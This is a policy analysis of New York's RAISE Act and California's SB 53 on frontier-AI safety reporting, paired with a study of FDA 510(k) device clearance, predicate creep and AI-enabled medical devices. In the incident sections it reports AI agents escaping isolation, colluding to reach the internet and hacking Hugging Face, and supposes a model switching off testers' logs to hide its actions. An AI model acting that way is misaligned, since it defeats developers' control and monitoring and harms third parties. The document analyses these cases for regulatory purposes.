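A developer that wants to avoid penalties also has a reason to promise "appropriate evaluations" in its framework instead of naming a test, a score and a date. New York's requirement to describe matters "in detail" discourages such vague promises, but how strongly will depend on what DIGIT accepts.

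### What counts as a catastrophic risk

The act requires a company to assess and summarize only catastrophic risks. It defines these as foreseeable and material risks that a single incident will kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in property damage. The incident must also involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carrying out a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading the control of its developer or user.

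Some dangerous abilities fall outside this definition. The part on cyberattacks covers a model that acts by itself, so it does not obviously cover one that writes attack code for a criminal who directs the operation. The word "single" also excludes damage that is large only when added up across many attacks. If a model made possible a thousand separate ransomware attacks costing $5 million each, the total would be $5 billion, but no one attack would come near the limit.

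The act also excludes information that anyone can find in substantially similar form from a source other than an AI model. Critics of the 2023 pandemic exercise at MIT raised the same point. The exclusion is sensible for a model that repeats an encyclopedia article, but harder to apply to one that collects steps from forty scientific papers, corrects the errors and explains the result to a beginner. The finished set of instructions may not have been public, even though each step was. The developer makes the first judgment about whether the exclusion applies.

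### Redactions and modified models

Developers may redact the published documents where necessary to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with another law. A report that explained exactly how a model had helped with a pathogen would itself be a hazard, but the law therefore allows companies to black out the passages that would reveal most about a dangerous capability.

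The developer must describe, as far as it safely can, what kind of material it has removed and why, and must keep the full version for five years. A long redaction in the biology section, made for public safety, gives readers some information, and an official could fairly ask about it. The act does not require the company to send the full version to DIGIT, although the office may consider requiring companies to send it their frameworks. At present, an official may therefore see only what is on the public website. DIGIT will already have a confidential channel for other reports, so receiving unredacted versions the same way would not be hard.

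A company must publish a transparency report for each new frontier model and each "substantially modified" version of an old one. The act lets the company define that phrase but requires it to explain in its framework how it decides. This is better than the Chinese standard, which doesn't define "important" updates, because outsiders can read the company's rule and criticize it.

A poor rule could still let large changes in capability go unreported. Suppose a developer counts a model as substantially modified only if further training adds 20% to the original computation. A short round of training on hacking problems might use 1% and greatly improve the model's ability to break into networks, but the company would not have to report it. A rule based on test scores would catch the change if the company ran the tests after every update. Frontier developers below the revenue limit have no framework,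 so they don't have to write down any rule.

### Internal use and incident reports

*New York Could Share Frontier AI Safety Reports Nationwide Without New Legislation* (Narayan, 2026) points out that laboratories often run more advanced models in-house than they sell, sometimes with fewer safeguards. Transparency reports do not cover these models because the companies have not released them. Under a separate RAISE Act requirement, large developers must send DIGIT a confidential summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from their internal use of frontier models, every three months or on another schedule that DIGIT agrees to.

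This document may be the most useful one the state receives. It can arrive before a model is on sale, and the company has less reason to withhold information than it does in public. Its weakness is that the word "any" does not by itself require a company to carry out an assessment. The framework has to fill that gap by setting out how and when the company will assess internal use.

The last channel is for critical safety incidents. Every frontier developer, large or not, must report an incident within 72 hours of determining that it has occurred or learning enough to reasonably believe it has. The report includes the date, the reasons the event qualifies, a short description and whether internal use was involved. If there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the company has 24 hours to tell the police or another suitable authority. Members of the public can also file reports.

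The attorney general can seek up to $1 million for a large developer's first violation and up to $3 million for each later one. Violations include missing documents, unreported incidents, false statements and failure to follow the framework. Smaller frontier developers must also report incidents, but the penalty clause does not mention them.

### A model that can break into a bank

Suppose a developer is testing a new model before release, and a bank agrees to let the model attack its live network. The model finds a previously unknown flaw, gets in and reaches the customer database without human help. The testers stop it there, the bank loses nothing, and nobody is injured. A critical safety incident can take four forms.

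| Form of incident | Does it apply here? |
|---|---|
| Someone accesses, alters or steals the model's weights without permission, causing death or bodily injury | No. The weights stayed where they were, and there was no injury. |
| A catastrophic risk materializes and causes harm | No. The bank suffered no harm. |
| The developer loses control of the model, causing death or bodily injury | No. The testers kept control, and there was no injury. |
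| The model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to bring out such behavior, and in a way that shows a materially greater catastrophic risk | No. The model did what the testers asked and hid nothing from them. |

The company has just discovered that its model can break into a bank, but it does not owe a report, so the 72-hour deadline does not apply. Only the fourth form can apply without actual harm, and it requires deception. If the model had switched off the testers' logs to hide its route, the company would probably have owed a report, because the test was designed to elicit hacking, not deception.

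The state could still learn of the finding later. If the company releases the model, its transparency report must summarize the assessment, as long as the framework treats an attack like this as a catastrophic risk. If the company uses the model internally, the next quarterly summary should cover the assessment, up to three months later. If the company's revenue is below $500 million, neither rule applies, and it could release the model after publishing little more than a contact address and the languages the model supports.

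According to Narayan, OpenAI was testing the hacking skills of a group of AI agents in July 2026, with the usual safeguards switched off. Most of the agents were copies of an unreleased research model. They were meant to stay isolated from one another, but they found a way to communicate, worked together to reach the internet and hacked into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

New York's law was not yet in force, but California's was, and it lists the same four forms of incident. The first and third require an injury, and the second probably requires catastrophic damage. The fourth requires deception, and lawyers could argue either way about whether there was any. The agents certainly got past their developer's controls, but using an unguarded channel is not obviously a deceptive technique. The company's duty to report one of the most serious AI incidents of the year might have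 depended on whether it counted as one.

According to the California committee's analysis, legislators limited several kinds of incident to those that "actually result in harm", one of a series of changes made to meet opponents' concerns. They also folded a separate definition of "dangerous capabilities" into the definition of catastrophic risk. New York later narrowed its list of incidents too. According to a summary in the National Law Review, the incidents to report under the December 2025 text included the escape of model weights, critical failures of technical controls and unauthorized use of a model. The March amendment replaced that list with California's. The Hugging Face intrusion looks much more like a failure of controls than like anything on the current list.

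### California and Illinois

California's law is the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, better known as SB 53. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed a stricter bill in 2024 and then convened a group of experts, whose report shaped SB 53. AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), a copy of the enacted text, contains nearly the same rules as New York's law on the framework, the transparency report and redaction. The two laws differ mostly in what companies send to the state, which in California goes to the Office of Emergency Services.

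| | New York | California |
|---|---|---|
| Registration | Every two years | None |
| Deadline for incident reports | 72 hours | 15 days |
| Who can change the quarterly schedule for internal-use summaries | The developer, if the office agrees | The developer |
| First public report on incidents | From January 1, 2028 | From January 1, 2027 |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million, then $3 million | $1 million |

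California's law can work without a register because a company's other duties do not depend on registering. The lack of a register probably matters little while there are only a few large, well-known developers. It would matter more if a little-known company trained a model above the threshold, since California would have no list to check for that company. New York would have a list, but the company would still have to register itself.

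California also protects whistleblowers. An employee who assesses or manages critical safety risks can go to the attorney general, even if no incident has occurred, with reasonable cause to believe that the company's activities pose a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk. In the bank example, a worried tester might tell the state what the company had no duty to report. Legislators removed contractors from this protection, which leaves a gap if outside firms do the testing. The amended New York act has no matching section, although in September 2026 the state's attorney general publicized a portal for whistleblowers in the technology industry.

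It is too early to judge SB 53 by the information it has produced. The law does not require the Office of Emergency Services to publish anything about the incidents it has reviewed until January 1, 2027, and the incident reports and internal-use summaries are exempt from the state's public records act. The first public report will contain only anonymized totals, and it may be brief because the law covers so few companies that even a careful total could identify one. The attorney general's first report on whistleblowers is also due from January 1, 2027.

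Illinois's SB 315 has similar requirements and adds independent audits of safety compliance, according to Chip Dispatch. An earlier version of California's bill also required audits, starting in 2030, but legislators dropped them. An auditor can check whether a company ran the tests it promised and reported the results accurately, which New York and California have no routine way of doing. A compliance audit is less useful if the company promised weak tests. To learn what the model can do, the auditor would have to test it again or at least examine how the company tested it.

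### "Trust but verify"

Supporters of these laws argue that legislators know too little to write detailed rules and need a way to learn more. They do not claim that the filings will reveal every dangerous model. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Carnegie Endowment, describes an "evidence dilemma": governments that act too early may lock in rules that do not work, while those that wait may leave the public exposed to serious harm. SB 53 is meant to ease the dilemma by producing evidence for later laws. It leaves companies to design their own precautions, since they have most of the expertise, and lets public bodies check what they say.

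John Bailey reaches a similar view in *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), published by the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank that is generally skeptical of regulation. He calls mandated transparency the right starting point for a technology that changes faster than detailed rules can. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* finds signs of a consensus on published safety frameworks, and counts bills in Michigan and Massachusetts as well as the three state laws.

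The argument for trusting companies to write their own frameworks is good, because a fixed test written into law in 2023 would be useless for the models of 2026, while a framework can change every year. Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law* observes that much of SB 53 turns into law what the main companies already say they do. That limits how much new information the law can produce, but it also stops a company from quietly dropping a promise when a competitor gets ahead, because the company must publish any material change to its framework within 30 days and give a reason.

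SB 53 is weaker on verification. The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation argues in *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) that the law has no systematic way to verify compliance. Enforcement would depend on press reports, whistleblowers' tips and the attorney general's suspicions. The law's text supports this criticism, since it gives the Office of Emergency Services reports but no routine right to test a model or inspect a company's records. Singer and colleagues are more hopeful, but they too say that California needs to strengthen its system for evaluating models and make sure it receives enough information about serious incidents.

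The ban on false statements partly substitutes for verification. In both states, a frontier developer may not make a materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk from its models or how it manages that risk. Large developers also may not mislead anyone about whether they follow their frameworks. If a company found that its model could hack into a bank but published a report saying it had found no serious cyber risk, it could face a penalty even if nobody misused the model. Before these laws, the same statement in a voluntary report would have carried much less legal risk.

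This has two limits. First, a statement is not a violation if the company made it in good faith and it was reasonable in the circumstances. A developer that tested its model badly and sincerely believed the result would probably not be in violation, so the rule deters lying much better than it deters weak elicitation. Second, someone has to discover the lie. The duty to keep unredacted documents for five years helps, because it leaves investigators a record of what the company knew.

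The definition of an incident also weakens the plan to gather evidence. It mostly leaves out cases where a model showed an alarming ability but nothing terrible followed, although legislators would learn the most from these cases about whether frontier models are becoming dangerous. A report of no critical incidents in 2026 could mean that models were safe, or that several of them could hack into banks but had not yet hurt anyone.

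### Who will read the filings

In September 2026, Governor Hochul announced the first full-time hire at New York's AI oversight office. Marc Gilman, a technology lawyer and former head of compliance at an AI security company, became deputy director. Registration was then due to open within two months (Spangler, 2026, *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces*). In November the attorney general announced a separate unit to enforce the act. A leader had been chosen, and hiring was still under way.

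A lawyer can tell whether a company has filed on time and covered every topic, but judging whether a biology test was hard enough takes different skills. New York plans to draw on a research center at Binghamton University for these skills, backed by $55 million in donations and public capital funding. The center will independently evaluate advanced AI systems and help DIGIT review the frameworks. It could supply much of the verification that the act lacks if companies give it proper access to their models, but the act does not require them to do so.

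People who understand these systems also move between the companies and the state. One contributor to the Carnegie report now works at California's Office of Emergency Services, which should help that office interpret what it receives. Another contributor, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, who co-wrote the 2023 call for a national registry, has joined Anthropic.

States could also share the work. Narayan suggests that New York pass confidential safety reports to other states through an existing platform for financial regulators, which would need no new legislation. The RAISE Act already allows DIGIT to send incident reports and internal-use summaries to other government bodies. The federal government may not welcome these efforts, since President Trump's December 2025 order set up a task force to challenge state AI laws.

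### The proposed RAISE Act 2.0

Two New York legislators, Andrew Gounardes and Jordan Wright, introduced a much stronger bill at the end of October 2026. According to StateScoop's *New York’s RAISE Act 2.0 would expand AI oversight* (2026), the bill would apply to companies that develop frontier models and have spent more than $1 billion on them over three years. It would therefore cover a well-funded laboratory that has not yet sold anything, which the current revenue test can exclude.

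Covered companies would report every quarter on how much of their AI research is automated, including whether they use their models to speed up work on the next ones. State-licensed examiners would evaluate companies' safety practices and risk assessments. Ben Snyder of Encode AI, a group that campaigns for AI safety laws, told StateScoop that examiners need the same technical background as the companies' own researchers, so that companies cannot run "circles around them". He said that outside researchers who investigated the Hugging Face intrusion had only a few days and limited access to company information.

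The bill would also let officials act on what they learn. DIGIT could limit the computing power a developer uses for training or automated research when necessary to reduce catastrophic risk, and the attorney general could ask a court to stop a dangerous activity or restrict a model's release in New York. Under the present act, an official who reads an alarming summary can ask questions and pass the document on, but has no express power to restrict the model's release.

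Companies would have 72 hours to report a significant increase in a model's risk, even if no one had been harmed. The developer in the bank example would probably have to tell the state that week, unless it could argue that the increase was not significant.

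## Medical devices cleared by comparison with earlier devices

The RAISE Act 2.0 would make developers report significant increases in a model's risk, which they can identify only by comparison with an earlier level. American medical device law has relied on comparison since 1976. To sell a moderately risky device, a company usually has to show only that the device is as safe as one already on sale. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) clears thousands of devices a year this way, and researchers have counted how many were later recalled by their manufacturers.

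### How a device gets clearance

The route takes its name from section 510(k) of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act. A manufacturer must file at least 90 days before it puts a device on the market. Although the filing is called a "premarket notification", the company cannot sell the device until the FDA issues an order finding it substantially equivalent to an earlier device, called a predicate. FDA's *Best Practices for Selecting a Predicate Device to Support a Premarket Notification* (2023), a draft guide for manufacturers, describes the five steps of this decision.

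1. The manufacturer chooses a predicate. This can be a device sold before May 28, 1976, when the current law began, a device that the FDA has moved out of its highest risk class, or a device that went through the 510(k) process itself. A company can name several predicates, for instance to combine features of two products.
2. The FDA decides whether the new device and the predicate have the same intended use.
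3. The FDA compares the technology. If the materials, design, energy source or other features differ significantly, it asks whether the differences raise different questions of safety and effectiveness.
4. If they do not, the FDA reviews the manufacturer's data to see whether the new device is as safe and effective as the predicate. The data usually come from bench tests, which are laboratory tests of the device itself, and less often from patients.
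5. The FDA issues its order, and the company can start selling.

An infusion pump feeds a drug into a vein. Suppose a company replaces the pump's buttons with a touchscreen. Both versions raise the same questions, such as whether a nurse can set the dose correctly and whether the pump then delivers it, and the company can answer them in a laboratory. A pump that used a blood sensor to set the dose automatically would probably raise different questions, so the old pump could not be its predicate.

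*Mapping the genealogy of medical device predicates in the United States* describes the two main routes for a device with no suitable predicate. The De Novo route is for new kinds of device with low or moderate risk, and a device that gets through it can become a predicate. Premarket approval is for high-risk devices, and regulators assess their safety directly.

| | 510(k) clearance | Premarket approval |
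|---|---|---|
| What the company must show | The device is as safe and effective as its predicate | There is reasonable assurance that the device is safe and effective |
| Usual evidence | A comparison and bench tests | Clinical data as well as bench tests |
| Typical risk | Moderate | High |

The two standards produce different results when the predicate is dangerous. *Identification of predicate creep under the 510(k) process* notes that substantial equivalence shows at most that a device adds no new hazards and works at least as well as its predicate. If the predicate injures one patient in ten, a new device that does the same can meet this standard with an entirely accurate filing. A 510(k) filing therefore shows how two devices differ, but it shows how dangerous the new one is only if someone already knows how dangerous the old one was.

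Between 1976 and 1995, nearly all artificial hips that reached the American market went through the FDA's 510(k) process, which clears devices by comparing them with earlier devices. *Improving the Postmarket Surveillance of Total Joint Arthroplasty Devices* reports that 701 hip devices were cleared this way, while 34 went through premarket approval. Manufacturers of the 701 did not have to provide clinical data on safety and effectiveness.

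### Changes that need no new filing

Manufacturers often change devices that the FDA has already cleared. Under FDA regulations, they must file again for any change that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness, and for any major change in the intended use. For other changes, the company writes down its reasons for not filing and keeps them in its own records. A new supplier for the pump's plastic case might need only this kind of note, while a new formula for calculating doses would probably need a filing.

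The company makes this decision first, much as AI developers in New York will decide which versions of a model are "substantially modified". But the FDA gives manufacturers more detailed instructions. It tells them to compare the changed device with the version it last cleared, and to consider the combined effect of all changes since then. A company that makes twenty small changes should not compare each version only with the one before. After a new clearance, however, the company compares later changes with the newly cleared version.

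### Predicate creep

The FDA cleared most predicates by comparison with even earlier devices, so the comparisons form a chain. Small differences can add up along the chain until the latest device differs greatly from the first, which is called predicate creep.

Suppose that each device may exceed its predicate by 5% on some measure, such as the force it applies to tissue. After *n* generations, the latest device exceeds the first by this factor:

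1.05ⁿ, which for n = 10 is about 1.63

The tenth-generation device applies about 63% more force than the original, although no reviewer saw a difference of more than 5% between a device and its predecessor. After twenty generations, the increase is about 165%.

Suppose that tissue tears when the force reaches 1.5 times the original level. The eighth generation is just below the limit, at 1.48 times, and the ninth exceeds it, at 1.55. A reviewer comparing the ninth device with the eighth sees the usual 5% increase over a product that works well. The filing would reveal the danger only if it included a comparison with the original device or with a measured limit for tissue.

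This arithmetic holds only if every change goes in the same direction. If each generation's change were equally likely to be 5% up or 5% down, the typical net change after ten would be only about 5% × √10, or 16%. But competition often pushes products in one direction, toward being stronger, smaller or faster, and AI developers nearly always try to make the next model more capable.

In a large sample of devices cleared between 2003 and 2018, the newest predicate in a filing was on average 3.6 years old. At that pace, a chain of devices starting in 1976 would reach its tenth generation in 2012.

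A device's stated purpose can also change gradually. According to *Identification of predicate creep under the 510(k) process*, a study of a surgical robot, the FDA never clearly defined "intended use" and "indications for use". Companies interpreted the terms generously, and reviewers applied them inconsistently. Over time, this led the FDA to clear greatly altered and even novel devices as equivalent to established products.

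Companies may also have a commercial reason to compare new devices with their own earlier ones, which lengthens the chain. *How medical device startups describe their products may affect clearance times* (Nordqvist, 2026) reports on a study of 239 venture-backed companies whose devices the FDA cleared between 2001 and 2019. Companies tended to get a first product cleared sooner when they compared it with a focused set of established devices. For a second product, those that used their own earlier device as the predicate tended to be faster. That makes sense, since a reviewer has less to learn about a familiar design, but it rewards companies for keeping each comparison narrow. The study covered only successful applications, so it cannot show whether the same choice affects the chance of refusal.

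### The metal-on-metal hip

An artificial hip has a ball attached to the thigh bone and a cup fixed in the pelvis. In a metal-on-metal hip, both surfaces are metal. DePuy, a subsidiary of Johnson & Johnson, sold a range of these hips under the name Articular Surface Replacement, or ASR.

One of DePuy's filings for the range, hosted by Innolitics, describes one-piece cups in two versions, one with three spikes to hold it in the bone and one without. The matching cobalt-chrome balls were 57 to 63 mm wide, about twice the 28 mm common in older hip replacements. DePuy called the cups a "line extension" of a system the FDA had already cleared under filings K040627 and K073413. The first two digits give the year, so an official looking for the basis of this clearance would turn to filings from 2004 and 2007, and then to the earlier devices named in those.

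*The 510(k) Ancestry of a Metal-on-Metal Hip Implant* (Ardaugh, Graves and Redberg, 2013) traces an ASR hip's predicates all the way back and finds 95 different devices. Manufacturers could claim equivalence to parts of earlier devices as well as to whole ones, and the FDA might have cleared those earlier devices by comparison too. The ball and cup of a hip wear against each other, so a ball with a good record in one hip and a cup with a good record in another may still wear badly together, and neither record can show this.

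None of this required a clinical trial of the new hip. UCSF's *A Call to Prevent Unsafe, High-Risk Medical Devices From Reaching Patients* (2013), the university's account of the same work, says that the rate of repair surgery for metal-on-metal hips was often at least four times the rate for traditional ones. As the metal surfaces rubbed together, they released tiny particles. *Framing the failure of medical implants*, a study of British press coverage, reports that doctors linked patients' unexplained pain to high levels of these particles in the blood. Blood tests could show that a hip might be failing even when the patient felt no pain.

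The first strong warning about the ASR came from Australia's joint replacement registry, which records operations, the implants used and whether patients later need another operation, called a revision. DePuy introduced the ASR in 2003, and the registry reported high revision rates in 2007 and 2008. The British registry did the same in 2009, and DePuy recalled the ASR worldwide in August 2010. On May 6, 2011, the FDA ordered manufacturers of metal-on-metal hips to study how their products performed in patients, according to Pew Charitable Trusts' *Delays and Difficulties in Assessing Metal-on-Metal Hip Implants* (2012).

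The Australian registry recorded what happened to patients who received implants, but the FDA's files did not. The files described the ASR and listed its predicates, but officials could not have learned from them how often surgeons would have to replace it.

Manufacturers could use the 510(k) process for metal-on-metal hips even though the FDA classified these hips as high-risk. Congress had let high-risk device types already on sale in 1976 keep using that process until the FDA formally asked for premarket approval applications. It did not do so for metal-on-metal total hips until 2016.

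### Surgical mesh

Surgeons have used synthetic mesh to treat pelvic organ prolapse, in which organs such as the bladder press down against the wall of the vagina. Many of these mesh products descended from the ProteGen sling. *Recent advances in pelvic floor repair* traces the sling to Mersilene, a polyester hernia mesh that nobody had tested in the pelvic floor.

The FDA allowed the ProteGen mesh onto the market without clinical testing, according to *Global Convergence on the Bioethics of Surgical Implants*. Complications rose, including mesh wearing through the vaginal wall in 10% of cases, and ProteGen left the market. By then the FDA had cleared other companies' mesh on the basis of ProteGen, and withdrawing ProteGen did not cancel those clearances.

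Bench tests did not fill the gap, because a company could report everything the FDA asked for and still reveal little about how its mesh would behave in a patient. In 1999, the FDA told mesh companies to report how much pulling and pressure a product could take before it broke. It did not ask for fatigue tests, which show what happens when a material stretches repeatedly, as mesh does in a moving body. Researchers also knew little about the mechanics of the pelvic floor at the time, so nobody could say what a good test result would be.

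For years, the FDA cleared mesh for vaginal repair of prolapse by comparing it with earlier devices. In 2016, the agency moved the mesh into its highest risk class, which required companies to meet the higher standard of premarket approval. In 2019, it ordered the remaining manufacturers to stop selling these products because they had not shown reasonable assurance of safety and effectiveness.

Surgical meshes typically descend from many earlier devices. *The regulatory ancestral network of surgical meshes* examined 77 mesh products of all kinds that the FDA cleared between 2013 and 2015. Of the 74 that named their predicates, half cited only one. Tracing those predicates back gave a median of 33 ancestors per product, spread over about seven generations, and one product had 165. If each device differed from its predicate by 5%, seven generations would allow a difference of about 41%. The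 ancestry counts are too low because, in 128 cases, the tracing stopped at a device whose public documents were missing or did not name a predicate.

### What the recall studies found

The hip and the mesh are two of the worst cases, and most cleared devices never cause a scandal. *Association Between Regulatory Submission Characteristics and Recalls of Medical Devices* (2023), published in the medical journal JAMA, examined whether filings in general contain warnings. It covered 35,176 devices that the FDA cleared between 2003 and 2018, using a program to extract each device's predicates from its public documents. By the end of 2020, 4,007 of the devices (11.4%) had had a class I or class II recall, the two more serious of the FDA's three classes.

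| Feature of the filing | Change in the chance of a recall, in percentage points (95% confidence interval) | Change relative to the 11.4% average |
|---|---|---|
| Predicates with three or more ongoing recalls, compared with none | +9.31 (2.84 to 15.77) | +81.2% |
| One standard deviation more predicates | +1.25 (0.62 to 1.87) | +11.0% |
| Newest predicate older by one standard deviation | −0.78 (−1.29 to −0.30) | −6.8% |

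An official can learn very little about any one device from the number of predicates in its filing. When a filing has one standard deviation more predicates, the estimated chance of a recall is about 12.7% instead of 11.4%. This difference is reasonable evidence about how the process works in general, but too little to justify delaying a product.

Ongoing recalls are a stronger sign. Three or more raise the estimate from about 11% to about 21%, a likelihood ratio of roughly 2. The FDA could find these recalls by looking up the predicates in its own recall database, without asking the company for more tests.

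But only 0.8% of the devices, about 280, had predicates with that many recalls. If a fifth of those were later recalled, they would make up fewer than 60 of the 4,007 recalled devices. An official who relied on this sign alone would miss more than 98% of the recalled devices.

*Use of Recalled Devices in New Device Authorizations*, by Kadakia and colleagues in the same issue of JAMA, focused on class I recalls, in which a product is reasonably likely to cause serious harm or death. It found that devices were about six times as likely to have a class I recall if their predicates had had one. This pattern could arise because a flaw passes from one design to the next, because a careless manufacturer keeps using its own products as predicates, or because a type of device is hard to make safe.

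Companies can legally use many recalled devices as predicates. The law excludes any device that the FDA has removed from the market or that a court has found misbranded or adulterated. But manufacturers carry out most recalls voluntarily, and UCSF confirms that a voluntary recall does not disqualify a device.

### What a recall can prove

A recall shows that someone found a problem in a product's design, manufacturing or label serious enough to correct or remove the product. Only a design problem was necessarily present in the device that the FDA reviewed. Better review could not have caught a bad batch of plastic made years later, for example. A recall can also consist of just a new instruction sheet, so the 11.4% figure does not measure how many devices were dangerous.

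A device without a recall may still be dangerous. Hip implants can take years to fail, and doctors may blame the surgery or the patient before they suspect the device. The JAMA study followed devices cleared in 2003 for about 17 years, but those cleared in 2018 for only two or three. Companies that monitor their products closely may also issue more recalls than companies that ignore complaints.

The study was cross-sectional, so it cannot show that citing more predicates causes recalls. Complex devices probably need more predicates and have more parts that can fail. If complexity explains the link, a rule limiting companies to one predicate would change their paperwork but would not make devices safer.

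Recall rates for the two routes to market are also hard to compare. Pellerin, Adamson and Janney (2020) concluded in *Recall Rates of Total Knee Arthroplasty Devices* that recall rates for knee implants from 2007 to 2017 depended on the route. But a single premarket approval can cover many later versions of a device, while a company using the 510(k) route may file separately for each, so the result depends partly on what counts as one device. High-risk devices are also inherently more likely to cause harm.

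### The Institute of Medicine's verdict

The FDA asked the Institute of Medicine, an independent body that advised the government on health, to review the 510(k) process. The institute's report, *Medical Devices and the Public's Health* (2011), concluded that the process generally does not evaluate safety and effectiveness, and could not do so as long as its standard was substantial equivalence to an earlier device. The chains of comparisons begin with devices on sale before 1976, which nobody had systematically assessed. The report recommended replacing the process with a new system that would combine review before sale with better monitoring afterward.

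The committee said that clearance could not show whether a device was safe, but it did not say that cleared devices were unsafe. The FDA kept the clearance process.

There is a good case for keeping clearance by comparison. Most of these devices carry modest risks, and a clinical trial for every new thermometer or hospital bed would cost a lot and tell doctors little. A quick review also brings improvements to patients sooner. In the JAMA study, nearly 89% of devices had no class I or class II recall during the study period.

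Comparison can also provide evidence of safety. If surgeons have used an implant in 100,000 patients for fifteen years with few problems, a new version with a slightly different handle is very likely to be safe too. This conclusion requires knowing the old implant's record and which differences matter. Both are easier to know for a thermometer than for an implant that can take years to fail. Rita Redberg, who co-wrote the study of the ASR's ancestry, argues that high-risk devices should go through randomized trials, and adds that even premarket approval does not always require them.

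### The FDA's draft guidance on predicates

In 2018, the FDA proposed to push companies away from outdated technology and toward newer predicates. It considered publishing a list of devices cleared on the basis of older predicates, starting with those more than ten years old. But age turned out to be a poor guide to quality. After reading public comments, the FDA acknowledged that an older implant may have a long record of safe use, while newer software may be better protected against hackers. The JAMA study also found slightly fewer recalls when the newest predicate was older.

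The FDA took a different approach in September 2023. FDA's *CDRH's New Draft Guidances to Continue to Modernize the 510(k) Program* (2023), the transcript of a public webinar, introduces three drafts: one on choosing predicates, one on when to provide clinical data and one on implants. The draft on predicates recommends choosing a device that:

- went through well-established tests, such as those in a recognized standard
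- has continued to perform safely in use
- has no unresolved safety problems from its design or the way people use it
- has not had a design-related recall

To check these points, a company would search the FDA's databases of injuries, malfunctions and recalls. If it found many reports that battery failures in an infusion pump had seriously injured people, it should look for another predicate. If no better one existed, it should explain how its own pump avoids the problem. The company would also summarize its choice in the public record of the clearance.

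These steps would make filings more informative by adding evidence about what happened to people who used the earlier device. They would do little about predicate creep, because a company could choose a predicate with an excellent record and still add another 5%, and under the draft it would not be asked to compare its device with the first device in the chain.

The recommendations would not be binding even if finalized, and the draft leaves the standard for substantial equivalence unchanged. FDA's *CDRH Proposed Guidances for Fiscal Year 2026* puts all three drafts on its "Under Construction" list of documents that the agency will develop as resources permit. They had the same status the year before, according to the consultancy Emergo by UL (2025). The FDA aims to finalize, withdraw or reopen 80% of its drafts within three years of the end of public comment, and reports that it did so for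 14 of the 15 device drafts it issued in fiscal 2022. For the predicate draft, the three years end in December 2026. *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year* (Taylor, 2026) lists final guidance on devices containing AI and on surgical robots among the top priorities for fiscal 2027.

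## AI-enabled medical devices

Medical software that learns from data usually reaches the American market through comparison with an earlier device, as most artificial hips and surgical mesh did. The FDA's public list of AI-enabled devices had 1,614 entries after its update of September 4, 2026, according to IntuitionLabs' *FDA-Approved AI Medical Devices List* (2026). Of these, 42 date from 1995 to 2015 and 335 from 2025 alone. About three-quarters of the entries are for radiology.

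Nearly all of these devices came through the 510(k) process, which accounts for 96.7% of the AI devices authorized up to 2023. *Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices Authorized by the US Food and Drug Administration* (2025) reports that 159 of 168 came through it in 2024, and Innolitics reports 84 of 86 from April to June 2026. The total is approximate because the FDA finds AI devices by searching public documents for AI-related terms, and it warns that the list is not comprehensive.

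### From bone fractures to breast cancer

Muehlematter, Bluethgen and Vokinger (2023), in *FDA-cleared artificial intelligence and machine learning-based medical devices*, traced the predicates of AI devices cleared between 2019 and 2021. More than a third of the devices had an immediate predicate that did not use AI. In radiology, the AI's task changed frequently along the chain of predicates, which the researchers considered a safety concern.

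A reviewer may learn little about how a trained model fails from a predicate without AI, even one with an excellent record. For example, a model may do badly on images from a type of scanner that was missing from its training data, while a program that follows fixed rules can fail only for other reasons. Companies continued to use predicates without AI after 2021. Of the 141 different predicates for AI devices cleared in 2024, 50 had no machine learning. The typical predicate was only 2.2 years old, so a chain of predicates could reach its tenth generation in 22 years.

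*Beyond the Black Box*, a preprint by Youssef, Fronk and colleagues (2024), covers 98 programs that help radiologists detect, diagnose or prioritize disease, including some that do a different task from their predicate. Some of the 98 descend from OsteoDetect, an earlier program that looks for bone fractures and came through the De Novo route for new kinds of device in 2018. OsteoDetect then served as a predicate for Transpara, which looks for signs of breast cancer on mammograms. Transpara became the most common predicate for later breast programs of the same type, and a prostate cancer program also descends from it. Another company got its collapsed lung detector cleared by comparing it with a fracture detector.

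The researchers found none of these mismatches among the 73 programs that only prioritize urgent scans or mark suspicious areas. All the mismatches were among the 25 programs that also help with diagnosis.

A reviewer can learn how many breast tumors a program will miss only from tests of that program on mammograms, not from another program's success at finding broken wrists. So the value of the filing depends almost entirely on the quality of those tests. To judge a test, the reviewer needs to know its ground truth, the answers treated as correct when marking the software. A biopsy is a much better ground truth than one radiologist's opinion, because a score of 95% against that opinion means only that the software agreed with the radiologist 95% of the time.

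Youssef and colleagues looked for this kind of information in the FDA's public summaries, on product websites and in published papers.

| Information available | Devices, out of 98 |
|---|---|
| Instructions for the people who labeled the images | 0 |
| Access to the training data | 1 |
| Any account of the ground truth in the public summary | 42 |
| A peer-reviewed publication | 13 |
| A prospective study, which follows patients forward in time | 2 |

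Even among the 42 devices with some account of the ground truth, 27 summaries referred only to experts, without giving their qualifications.

### What the FDA knows and the public does not

Carey notes in *Radiology drives July FDA AI-enabled medical device update* that the public summaries leave out most of what companies submit. The FDA may therefore have labeling instructions and test results for many of these devices. The counts above are better evidence of how little an outside researcher can check than of what officials know.

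In April 2026, the FDA refused a request from Harrison.ai to exempt four types of radiology software from the 510(k) process under certain conditions. Carey reports in *FDA strikes down radiology AI 510(k) exemption arguments* that the agency had looked back at every submission it had cleared over several years for one type of computer-aided detection software. It had put all of them on hold at some point, in each case partly because of problems with the test methods or results. Many of the manufacturers had already taken a similar product through the process.

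These companies knew the rules and still submitted inadequate tests. Officials noticed because they examined the evidence and could pause the review. New York's AI office will receive summaries of test results, but it will have no approval power and no routine right to examine the tests. The FDA also rejected the idea that one clearance is evidence of the quality of a company's next product, writing that holding a clearance "may not reflect that a manufacturer is proficient" in developing such devices.

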